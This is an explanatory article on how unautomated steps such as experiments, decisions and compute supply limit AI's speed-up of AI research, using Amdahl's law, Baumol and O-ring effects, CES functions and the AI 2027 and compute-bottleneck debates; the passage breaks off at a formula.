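# How unautomated steps limit the speed-up of AI research

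## What steps make up AI research, and when is one of them a bottleneck?

AI research and development is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Researchers and engineers collect data, devise algorithms and training procedures, and run experiments to find out which of these work. AI systems now do some of this work, especially the programming. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

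Faster programming does not speed up everything else that a new model needs. Experiments take computing power and calendar time, someone has to judge the results, and new hardware takes time to arrive. A necessary step that improves more slowly than the others becomes a bottleneck, or weak link, and limits the pace of the whole process. Whether a step is a bottleneck depends on how much of the total time it takes and how much AI has already shortened the other steps.

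### From an idea to a shipped model

A researcher at a frontier laboratory (a company that trains the most capable models) might want to try sparse attention. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each word of a text to the other words. A sparse version relates each word to only some of them, which requires less computation but may reduce accuracy.

Choosing which idea to pursue takes little time but matters a great deal. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research institute Epoch AI. Six of them stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, though their accounts suggest that this work takes few hours.

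Writing the code comes next, and in 2024 it took up much of the working day. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention from the published literature. Another estimated that debugging took about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the first failure as debugging. These accounts predate agents that write and run code for hours on their own. AI now writes much of the code, so the accounts don't show how laboratories spend their time today.

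The researcher also needs data. Sparse attention helps mainly on long texts, so the team may have to gather long documents, clean them and decide what share of the training mix they should make up. One of Owen's interviewees described this routine as adjusting the mixture, seeing how the model performs and evaluating again. They noted that none of the automation tests under discussion covered this work, although it takes significant effort.

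The next step is to run small experiments, in which the team trains one small model with the change and one without it, and compares the two. Somebody has to secure a share of the computers, submit the jobs and watch for crashes. Owen's interviewees who worked at small scale hardly mentioned these chores, but those who worked on large-scale experiments found them a serious burden, and one painstakingly kept a spreadsheet of training jobs. Doing the chores faster doesn't shorten the run itself. In the interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint on faster progress, even in a scenario with advanced AI.

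Suppose the model with sparse attention scores slightly worse. The idea may be bad, the code may contain a bug, or the difference may be due to chance. One of Owen's interviewees likewise said that if an AI agent reports that a method failed, the researcher cannot tell whether the method or the agent is at fault. A surprising result also sends the researcher back to an earlier step, with a new hypothesis, more code and another run. The steps therefore form a loop, and one idea may go through it many times.

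A change that helps a small model can fail in a large one, so the team repeats the comparison at several sizes and extrapolates. It often does this with scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from model size, data and computing power. Larger trials occupy more computers.

After that, the people in charge of the main training run, which produces the model the company will ship, decide whether to include the change. The change competes with other teams' proposals and may interact badly with them. An error at this point can ruin a very expensive run. The competition has grown. Anthropic reports that its staff, working with capable models, now generate far more ideas and initiatives than the company can pursue.

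*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists raising money, hiring, and buying or renting computers among the functions on which an organisation's research depends. A researcher may never take part in any of them, but they determine how many experiments the laboratory can run at once.

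Toner and colleagues divide the core work by job. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results, rank ideas and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code, monitor the experiments, fix bugs and build datasets. AI has advanced further in the engineers' work. According to Anthropic, Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still falls well short of them in choosing goals. That is a company's judgement of its own product, but it agrees with Owen's interviews two years earlier, in which all the interviewees expected implementation to be automated before hypothesis creation or the analysis of results.

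### Faster tasks, more productive researchers, faster progress

AI "speeding up research" may refer to any of three quantities. Task speed-up is how many times faster one kind of work, such as coding, gets done with AI than without it. A researcher's productivity is how much useful research one person produces in a given time, across everything the job involves. Progress speed-up is how many times faster AI systems improve than they would if AI did no research.

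METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example in a note on task substitution. A software engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to the code), each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents, so the task speed-up on pull requests is 2. The same work now takes six hours, a gain of 1.33 times. The engineer uses the two free hours to write four more pull requests. The day's output would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 1.5 times. If the engineer divides the time sensibly, the gain in value is between 1.33 and 1.5, depending on how well extra pull requests substitute for documents.

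The range widens when AI makes some tasks very quick. People then do tasks they would never have done by hand, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". Counting the hours saved on these tasks overstates the gain.

Kwa (2026) estimates how much an increase in code output speeds up AI progress, in a METR note that presents a personal view and that others at METR dispute. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, that AI helps with nothing else, and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Productivity then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Progress also depends on computing power, so Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, with an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power. This gives a speed-up in progress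 of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77 times.

So producing eight times as much code less than doubles the pace of research. The exact figures are unreliable. AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing, and Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. But AI also helps with work other than coding, which Kwa's assumption leaves out.

Progress speed-up is the hardest of these quantities to observe because nobody can see how fast the same laboratory would have moved without AI, so in practice people compare with the past. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The policy's threshold is met when capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI, rather than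 more computing power or another input, plausibly explains the change. The choice of measure makes a large difference. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model put their own productivity gain at about 12 times in October 2026, while the company's capability index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

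### Amdahl's law and a 100-hour example

Amdahl's law shows how a task speed-up carries over to the whole. The computer architect Gene Amdahl formulated the idea in the 1960s for programs of which only a part can run on several processors at once, but the arithmetic fits any process whose parts follow one another:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on steps that AI speeds up, and k is the factor by which it speeds them up. The overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however large k is.

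Suppose one research idea takes 100 hours: 40 of coding, 25 of waiting for experiments, 10 of data work, 10 of evaluation and 15 of decisions. These figures are invented for illustration.

| What AI speeds up | Hours left | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1 |
| Coding, ten times | 64 | 1.56 |
| Coding, to an instant | 60 | 1.67 |
| Coding, data and evaluation, ten times | 46 | 2.17 |
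| Everything except decisions, ten times | 23.5 | 4.3 |
| Everything except decisions, to an instant | 15 | 6.7 |

Once coding goes ten times faster, making it instant saves only four more hours. Waiting for experiments, at first a quarter of the total, now takes 25 of 64 hours, or 39%. Halving that wait now raises the overall pace by 24%, compared with 14% at the start. The bottleneck has moved to experiments, although they take as long as before. When everything except decisions goes ten times faster, decisions take 15 of the remaining 23.5 hours and become the bottleneck. A step can therefore seem unimportant for years, as planning did in 2024 when measured by hours, and then become the main constraint because the other steps have shrunk.

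The calculation is too simple in several ways, which can make its estimate of the speed-up too high or too low. It leaves the other steps unchanged, but at Anthropic, human review of code became a new bottleneck as more code moved through the company. If faster coding added ten hours of review to the example, 74 hours would remain and the speed-up would fall from 1.56 to 1.35. But waiting may slow research less than the table implies, since a researcher can work on a second idea while an experiment for the first one runs.

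Amdahl's law also holds the mix of work fixed, so it gives exactly 1.33 for METR's engineer, the lower end of the range. In Kwa's case, where a researcher spends half their time coding and coding becomes eight times faster, Amdahl's law multiplies the researcher's productivity by 1.78, while Kwa's formula multiplies it by 2.83. (The resemblance to the 1.77 for progress is a coincidence.) Kwa's figure is higher because researchers in that formula keep spending half their time on code and get some value from the extra code, whereas under Amdahl's law they only finish the same work sooner. Which figure is more accurate depends on how easily one kind of work can substitute for another, which economists model with a CES function.

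The hours spent on a step are a poor measure of what it contributes. For example, choosing a better idea can save whole rounds of experiments. One of Owen's interviewees emphasised that automation could affect a project much more, or much less, than one would expect from the number of hours it replaces.

### Where the automation of these steps might lead

The participants in CSET's workshop came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They largely expected laboratories to use AI in research more and more, and they disagreed about the result. Toner and colleagues found that people often talked past each other because they had different pictures of the process in mind:

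- Explosion. AI takes over an ever larger share of the work, and each gain helps to automate the next step. Steps that resist at first soon give way, and the productivity gain goes from 10 times to 100 and then 1,000.
- Fizzle. AI takes over more and more here too, but the same inputs yield too little new science to keep the improvement going, and capabilities level off early.
- Amdahl's law. AI automates coding and the running of experiments, for example, but not the invention of new research programmes or the operation of data centres. Those steps hold the overall pace down, and people stay closely involved.
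- Expanding pie. As AI takes over old steps, researchers keep finding that progress calls for new kinds of contribution which AI cannot yet make. Research may move very fast with people still at its centre.

In the 100-hour example, making coding ten times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1.56 under all of these pictures. They differ in the other 60 hours, where the 15 hours of decisions may shrink, stay the same, or be replaced by new work for people. A laboratory that has automated its coding has therefore learned little about which picture is right.

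Toner and colleagues go further and doubt that evidence will settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain away results it did not expect. At the time of the workshop, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer. A rising share of automated tasks is just as ambiguous. It may mean that the rest will follow, or only that the tasks easiest to specify and check were automated first.

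Toner and colleagues propose two observations that would still help. One is whether human researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI cannot do. The other is how quickly AI progresses from engineering to conducting experiments, then to proposing them, and finally to setting the direction of research. However, evidence about the last of these stages may appear only shortly before full automation.

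## Why might the slowest step set the pace of the whole?

Amdahl's law describes a single project with a fixed list of parts. The broader claim that a few slow steps can hold back AI research, however good AI becomes at everything else, comes from economics. Economists first made the argument about whole industries and later about the production of ideas. Their formula includes Amdahl's law as a special case, and the outcome depends on how well more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another.

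### The Baumol effect and the O-ring theory

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described what happens when productivity grows in one industry and stands still in another, which he called unbalanced growth. In an economy that produces only cars and live music, machines might let each worker build more cars every year, but a string quartet still needs four players for the full length of the piece. Musicians' wages have to rise roughly in line with factory wages, or the musicians would leave for the factory. A concert therefore becomes more expensive relative to a car, and if people still want concerts, music takes a growing share of their spending.

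In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones point to the same pattern in real economies. Agriculture and manufacturing became much more productive and shrank as a share of GDP, while sectors that improved slowly, perhaps including many services, took a larger share. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or cost disease.

In the example of a 100-hour research project, decisions rise from 15% of the total time to 64% when everything else goes ten times faster.

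| Speed of everything except decisions | Total hours | Share spent on decisions | Gain in pace from then halving decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 | 15% | 8% |
| 2 times | 57.5 | 26% | 15% |
| 10 times | 23.5 | 64% | 47% |
| 100 times | 15.85 | 95% | 90% |

Saving the same 7.5 hours raises the pace by 8% in the first row and by 90% in the last, so a laboratory gains more and more from working on the step that has been hard to automate.

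In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory (1993), a product requires many tasks, and a failure at one of them destroys much of the value of the others. The theory concerns the quality of each step rather than the time it takes. The 1986 Challenger accident partly inspired it. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts that the space shuttle took off in record cold, its O-rings (rubber seals between parts) turned brittle and leaked, and the shuttle exploded.

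Kremer multiplies the quality of the tasks together, with 1 standing for perfect work. If workers do ten tasks at a quality of 0.99 each, the product has 90% of its possible value. If the quality of one task falls to 0.5, the product has 46% of that value, and perfecting the other nine tasks raises this only to 50%. Similarly, a faulty evaluation in research can make a month of good engineering worthless, however quickly AI did it.

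### Bottlenecks in the production of ideas

Aghion, Jones and Jones applied these arguments to AI. They model production as a long list of tasks, each done by either people or machines, and combine the tasks through a "weak link" function, in which doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing enough of another. They apply the same function to research, where the output is new ideas and the tasks include analysing data, solving mathematical problems and carrying out experiments.

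Suppose machines take over some research tasks and then become ever more plentiful. The output of ideas rises at first, but the other tasks still need people, so the number of researchers eventually limits total output. In most versions of the model, this automation gives research a one-time boost and leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. But if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, a fixed number of researchers concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, and research effort can keep growing without new staff.

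Aghion and colleagues find that explosive growth requires machines to take over every task when the elasticity of substitution σ (how easily one input replaces another) is below 1. When σ equals 1, automating a large enough fraction of the tasks is sufficient. The difference matters for AI research because a laboratory might automate 95% of its work long before it automates the rest.

Even full automation may not be enough if some essential input hardly improves. Aghion and colleagues compare computing speed, which has risen by a factor of about 10^11 since the Second World War, with the efficiency of power plants, which has risen modestly and is constrained by physical limits. They add that good ideas may become harder to find as research advances. An AI could search faster than a person, but only among the same undiscovered ideas.

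Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses computers as a historical test. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The US economy has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification, the combustion engine and the internet arrived. Jones also shows in a lecture that only a few per cent of the economy's income goes to computers, although they are everywhere, because their prices have fallen so fast, which is how the Baumol effect applies to the input that improved.

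Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. In one of his illustrative calculations, as reported by Conversable Economist, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%.

The history of computing is good evidence that one input can improve enormously without speeding up the whole. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because the computers of the past fifty years did not learn to choose the matrix, whereas AI systems have moved from one research task to the next. Growth may also have stayed at 2% partly because ideas became harder to find, which would have held it down with or without weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) calls much of Jones's case sensible but expects automation to come sooner than he assumes. It therefore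 predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the fastest of Jones's main scenarios.

### The CES function and its ceiling

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, reduces the effect of AI on a research field to three main determinants: the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. A CES function with two inputs has one number for each of them. The initials stand for constant elasticity of substitution:

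Y = (a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·Z^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of research compared with its pace before AI, X is the work that AI speeds up, and Z is all the other work. X and Z both start at 1, so Y does too. The number a is X's initial share of time or money. The parameter ρ sets σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If X becomes 1% cheaper relative to Z, a laboratory that wants the most research for its money raises the ratio of X to Z by about σ%.

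When ρ is 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes and add up. As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, X^a·Z^(1−a). Kwa used this form to estimate the gain from extra code. When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, Y approaches the smaller input, so extra X adds nothing once X exceeds Z.

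The ceiling follows in three steps. Let X grow without limit while Z stays at 1. Because ρ is negative, X^ρ is 1 divided by a growing number, so it shrinks to zero and the first term disappears. What remains is

Y = (1 − a)^(1/ρ)

Since 1 − a is below 1 and the exponent is negative, the result is above 1 but finite, so adding more X speeds up research only up to a limit. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) relies on the same property in its simulations of the US economy. The next table shows the pace of research when X is initially half of the work (a = 0.5).

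| ρ | σ | X is 10 times as large | X is 100 times as large | X is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ, falling from 32 to 2 as σ falls from 0.83 to 0.5. If the half of the inputs that AI replaces becomes unlimited, Jones's 19% gain would require a much stronger bottleneck still, with σ = 0.2 (ρ = −4).

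The rows differ much less at a tenfold increase, where the pace lies between 1.8 and 3.2. A laboratory that has made half of its work ten times faster would therefore find it hard to tell from its own pace whether its ceiling is 2 or 32, or whether it has one at all. Getting close to a high ceiling also takes a very large increase in X. With ρ = −0.2, research reaches half of its maximum pace, 16 times the old one, only when X is almost 14,000 times its starting value.

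Amdahl's law is the case ρ = −1. Put −1 into the formula, set Z to 1, and write p for a and k for X:

Y = 1 / (p/k + (1 − p))

This is the same expression as before, with the same ceiling of 1/(1 − p). Although Amdahl's law requires a fixed amount of each kind of work, σ is 0.5 here and not 0 because X and Z stand for the speed of the work, and the hours that AI saves on coding are free for the other steps. If programmers could only program, and every idea still needed the same amount of each kind of work, faster coding would leave them idle and would not speed up the project.

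If coding takes up half the time and becomes eight times faster, the gain is 2.83 when ρ is near 0 (Kwa's figure) and 1.78 when ρ = −1 (the figure from Amdahl's law). When ρ = −0.5, the gain is 2.18. Choosing among these figures for AI research requires estimating σ from data.

### Newman's case against AI 2027

The argument bears on AI 2027, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in April 2025. In it, artificial superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the chance of events moving at least that fast at 20%.

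AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates that people working without AI would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, and another 95 to reach superintelligence in every field. With AI doing the research, its median dates put both stages between July 2027 and April 2028. This assumes that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 25 at the start of this period, 250 in the middle and 2,000 at the end.

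In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Steve Newman objects that speed-ups of this size are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every detail of the work. A 2,000-fold speed-up would cut the 100-hour project in the example to three minutes. If a single decision still took a person an hour, the speed-up could not exceed 100-fold. In Newman's experience, Amdahl's law often matters even when engineers are only trying to double a system's speed, and he calls a forecast of a 2,000-fold speed-up "pricing to perfection".

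Newman also argues that the forecast oversimplifies AI research. Besides designing, running and analysing experiments, laboratories collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety. He expects the list to grow as models take on more kinds of work, since fields such as law and business planning may each need their own data, experts and ways of judging answers. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others.

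One reader objected that if research takes people a century, they probably do some crucial part of it badly, and an AI that did this part well might finish much sooner. Newman replied with an example in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI is far better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40 and no real help with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so the speed-up cannot exceed 100, however good AI is at the 150. Newman allowed that excellent choices of experiment might compensate to some extent.

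Ryan Greenblatt made the most damaging reply, which concerned definitions. AI 2027 defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as an AI that outdoes every human researcher at the job, including whichever activity would otherwise be the bottleneck, so the ten unaided activities cannot exist once AI has reached the milestone. The forecast's superhuman researcher also works 30 times as fast as a person. Even if it is no better than people at the last 1% of the work, it does that 1% 30 times as fast, which raises the limit on the overall speed-up from 100 times to 3,000 times.

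In his follow-up, *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law limits research after each milestone and instead questioned how long it would take to reach one. If a superhuman AI researcher must be good at nearly everything, people have to build something close to a general superhuman intelligence without the help of one, and that may take longer than the forecast allows. The last unautomated activity is therefore still a bottleneck, but it delays the milestone instead of slowing the work that comes after.

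The definition also leaves some things out. Lifland said he was inclined to treat data collection separately from the speed-up, and an AI that does every researcher's job still has to wait for computers. Another reply under Newman's essay illustrates this point with pure mathematics, which also consists of many different tasks. It argues that a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all working at 1,000 times human speed, would surely advance mathematics more than 1,000 times faster. AI research is different because its experiments use computing power. On this view, a shortage of computing power is a much stronger argument against very large speed-ups than the variety of tasks is.

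### Ways around a slow step

AI 2027 anticipated the objection from Amdahl's law. It describes an AI that is excellent at choosing experiments but doesn't help carry them out, in a laboratory where carrying them out takes half of the researchers' time. Amdahl's law allows at most a twofold speed-up here. But if the AI picks experiments that are five times as informative, the laboratory can learn five times as much without running more of them.

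This reply treats progress as the number of experiments multiplied by the value of each. That is the Cobb-Douglas case, in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1 and output has no ceiling. Kremer's model also multiplies its inputs, but quality in it cannot exceed 1, so the weakest task still limits the product. How much AI research can speed up therefore depends on how far the value of each experiment can rise.

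One person replying to Newman guesses that much better research judgement and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of computing power more than 100 times as useful. They reason that the median employee of an AI company probably uses computing power ten times less effectively than the best one, so an AI that exceeded the best employee by two such tenfold gaps would be 100 times as effective. Both steps are intuition, since nobody in the exchange has measured the tenfold gap, and the extrapolation assumes that gains continue at the same rate beyond anything people have achieved.

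Newman accepts that better choices of experiment help, but he doubts that AI will make them soon enough. Choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, and he expects AI to acquire it long after it can carry experiments out. In the meantime, a laboratory can run plenty of experiments but still depends on people to choose them, the reverse of what the forecasters imagined. He also denies that progress can be calculated by multiplying together all the activities involved. A brilliant choice of experiment may save many runs, but it does not supply a missing dataset.

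A laboratory might also reorganise its work to depend less on the slow step. One of Newman's readers compared AI research with flight. Evolution needs millions of years to change an animal's body, but engineers built aeroplanes using methods that take years, without speeding evolution up. Similarly, an AI might avoid techniques that require months of experiments, make its discoveries by training very small models quickly, and do only one or two large training runs at the end. Newman replied that fast work on small models could improve some aspects of the final model and miss others. Laboratories repeat comparisons at several model sizes, which gives his reply some support.

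The present division of labour may not be necessary for progress either. Suppose a laboratory spends half its time planning and half coding because that split works well at today's speeds. Careful planning is worthwhile when an idea takes weeks to program. If programming takes minutes, researchers can plan less, write five versions and compare them. This replaces some human judgement with code, so σ between planning and coding is above zero. But comparing five versions requires five experiments, which shifts part of the load from the laboratory's planners to its computers.

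### What each side assumes about substitution

A commenter on Newman's follow-up offers a thought experiment that shows how much the value of σ matters. An AI company has the same computers as OpenAI but only 300 employees, of middling ability, who think and write code 100 times more slowly than real researchers. It would presumably make much slower progress than OpenAI. The commenter argues that if worse and slower researchers can cause a large slowdown, better and faster ones should cause a large speed-up.

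The CES function gives this symmetry only when σ is 1. The examples here change only researchers' speed and give their work a share of one half. With σ = 1, making researchers 100 times slower cuts progress to a tenth, and making them 100 times faster multiplies it by ten. With ρ = −1, the same changes make the company about 50 times slower or not quite twice as fast. With ρ = −0.2, they make it about 17 times slower or about six times faster. A person can therefore agree that the slow company would do badly and still reject the large speed-up. The commenter acknowledges that the symmetry could fail but doubts that it fails badly, which amounts to assuming that σ is not far below 1.

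The ceiling formula can be rearranged to give the largest share of the original work that can stay at its old speed if research is to reach each of AI 2027's speed-ups. Newman lists the speed-up for a superhuman coder as a factor of 5. The calculation assumes that all the other work becomes instantaneous, so in practice the share must be even smaller.

| Progress speed-up | ρ = −1 (Amdahl's law) | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −0.2 |
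|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 45% | 72% |
| 25 | 4% | 20% | 53% |
| 250 | 0.4% | 6.3% | 33% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 2.2% | 22% |

Newman's original objection assumes that some activities stay slow and that the others substitute for them about as poorly as in the column for Amdahl's law. If ρ is −0.2 instead, even the largest speed-up would still be possible with a fifth of the work staying as slow as it is now. The defenders of AI 2027 only need either AI to speed up every essential input, including researchers' use of computing power, or σ to be close enough to 1 that abundant work of one kind makes up for scarce work of another. Greenblatt's reply about definitions relies on the first possibility, and the argument about choosing better experiments relies on the second.

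Both sides also extrapolate with a single value of σ, although substitution probably becomes easier with time. A laboratory whose coding became ten times faster last month still has the computers, review rules and staff it chose when coding was slow. Over a year, it can hire different people, change the rules and design experiments that need less computing power. A forecast that fits decades of research into nine months leaves little time for such adjustments unless AI speeds them up too.

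## Does a fixed supply of computing power cap the speed-up?

Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a change to an AI model will help, so they have to test it by training models, which takes chips. Faster AI researchers don't add chips, and new chips take a long time to arrive. Over a few months, a laboratory's experiments therefore share a nearly fixed supply of computing power, which may limit how much AI can speed up research. Estimates of that limit range from about twice today's pace to no limit.

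A laboratory with 1,000 researchers and 30,000 chips for experiments has 30 chips per researcher. If it adds 99,000 AI researchers, each researcher has 0.3 of a chip, and a test that used to occupy one researcher's chips for a day now takes 100 days. The AI researchers can think longer about which tests to run, but they cannot all try out their ideas. They also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that coding by its own models took up 100 times as large a share of its research compute as six months before. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, read this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. Given the 100-fold rise, the share cannot have been above 1% at the start, but the coding models use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

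### Epoch AI's argument from manufacturing

The debate concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms, the better algorithms make better AI researchers, and progress keeps accelerating without extra hardware. Epoch AI argued that this could last only until compute runs short if compute and cognitive labour (the thinking that people or AI systems do in research) are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1. It knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used the economists Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. At that value, Epoch AI concluded, the explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

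Tom Davidson quotes and answers this argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought. He first restates it with a CES function that combines cognitive labour and compute, each with a share of one half. With a σ of 0.7 (ρ of about −0.4), software progress can reach at most about six times today's pace. The pace would then fall, because the number of chips is fixed and each new idea takes more experiments as researchers use up the easier ones. Davidson could not work out how Epoch AI arrived at "less than tenfold", but he considers the argument the best objection to a software intelligence explosion.

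He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at a factor between about 2 and 100. His main example uses ρ = −0.2, so an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of at most about 30. He thinks the true value for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. The table applies his formula with compute fixed.

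| Cognitive labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 66 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | no ceiling |

Davidson concludes that within his range, a fixed supply of compute would hardly slow an explosion in its early stages, when total cognitive labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution, but could well stop it later. The formula supports this for a tenfold or hundredfold increase, but at 1,000 times, progress with ρ = −0.2 is already only a third as fast as with ρ near 0.

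### Why factories may be a poor guide

Several of Davidson's reasons are about the reliability of the estimates borrowed from economics. Economists find ρ hard to measure, and their data usually cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the CES function over such a range, and economists chose its shape largely for mathematical convenience. These are good reasons to distrust a ceiling of six, but they don't show that it is higher.

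A more definite reason is that estimates of ρ tend to be higher over longer periods, when firms have more time to adjust. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that firms gradually invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI researchers to reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks instead of years. He also describes an extreme case, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt, where a vast number of AI researchers replace the computer by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson doesn't consider this practical. It would also use far more computing power than the experiment it replaced, because the AI researchers themselves run on chips.

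Manufacturing data also show the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers cleverer or quicker to think. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the AI 2027 forecasters, asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. This suggests ability matters a great deal in AI research, although it rests on the intuition of eight people.

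Davidson then argues that research needs compute only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability, so an intelligence explosion would increase the number of experiments as well as the supply of research labour. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs are informative. If each experiment uses 1% of a laboratory's compute, the laboratory can run at most 100 at once, however good its algorithms are.

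Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He also argues that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments. Algorithmic progress has not slowed as a result. A reader of the forum version of his note, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, replied that individual laboratories may have kept up their number of such experiments by spending more. A company whose main training run costs $100 million instead of $1 million can still run 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the main run, if it spends another $50 million on them instead of $500,000. The historical record therefore doesn't settle whether large experiments are necessary.

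Davidson estimates ρ mainly by working backwards from the ceiling on the speed-up. After thinking through what abundant researchers could do and discussing it with people in the field, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. The researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, design better ones and optimise every part of the software, whereas a washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities. He gets his range for ρ from the fact that a ceiling above 30 corresponds to a ρ above −0.2. Because the range restates his judgement about the ceiling, it would be circular to use it as evidence that the ceiling is high.

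Davidson's last reason, which he considers the most important, is that AI can improve by several routes. Laboratories could extrapolate from small experiments, build better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), or have models produce data for their successors. The CES function treats compute as essential, but a laboratory needs only one route that uses little compute and allows enough progress. Davidson puts the chance of a large software intelligence explosion at 10–40%. He defines this as software improvements that, within a year and on the same hardware, have the same effect as using at least 100,000 times as much training compute.

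### A ceiling that more chips would not raise

Another reader objected that the CES model gives a sensible ceiling only if labour and compute are roughly in balance at the start. Suppose that one slow researcher, Bob, were the only person working on AI, with all of today's chips. With ρ at about −0.4, the formula implies that billions of superintelligent colleagues would speed up his work only about fourfold, yet today's field is obviously more than four times as fast as Bob. Labour and compute are far out of balance in his case, and nobody would pay for another chip. Davidson replied that they are roughly in balance today, since laboratories pay very high salaries for good researchers and those researchers still ask for more compute.

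The reader's historical argument was harder to answer. The reader estimated that the compute available for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour grew perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times. If the two substituted poorly for each other, labour should have become a severe bottleneck, and compute's share of company budgets should have shrunk as it became cheaper. The reader thought that share had clearly not shrunk. Davidson accepted this as strong evidence against a low ρ in the simple model, but thought it much weaker evidence against a model whose second input is the number of near-frontier experiments, because that number has changed little. As training runs grow, a company needs far more compute to run the same number of these experiments.

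The same reader suggested a way to rescue the low ceiling, which treats the two inputs differently:

pace = g(compute) × m(labour)

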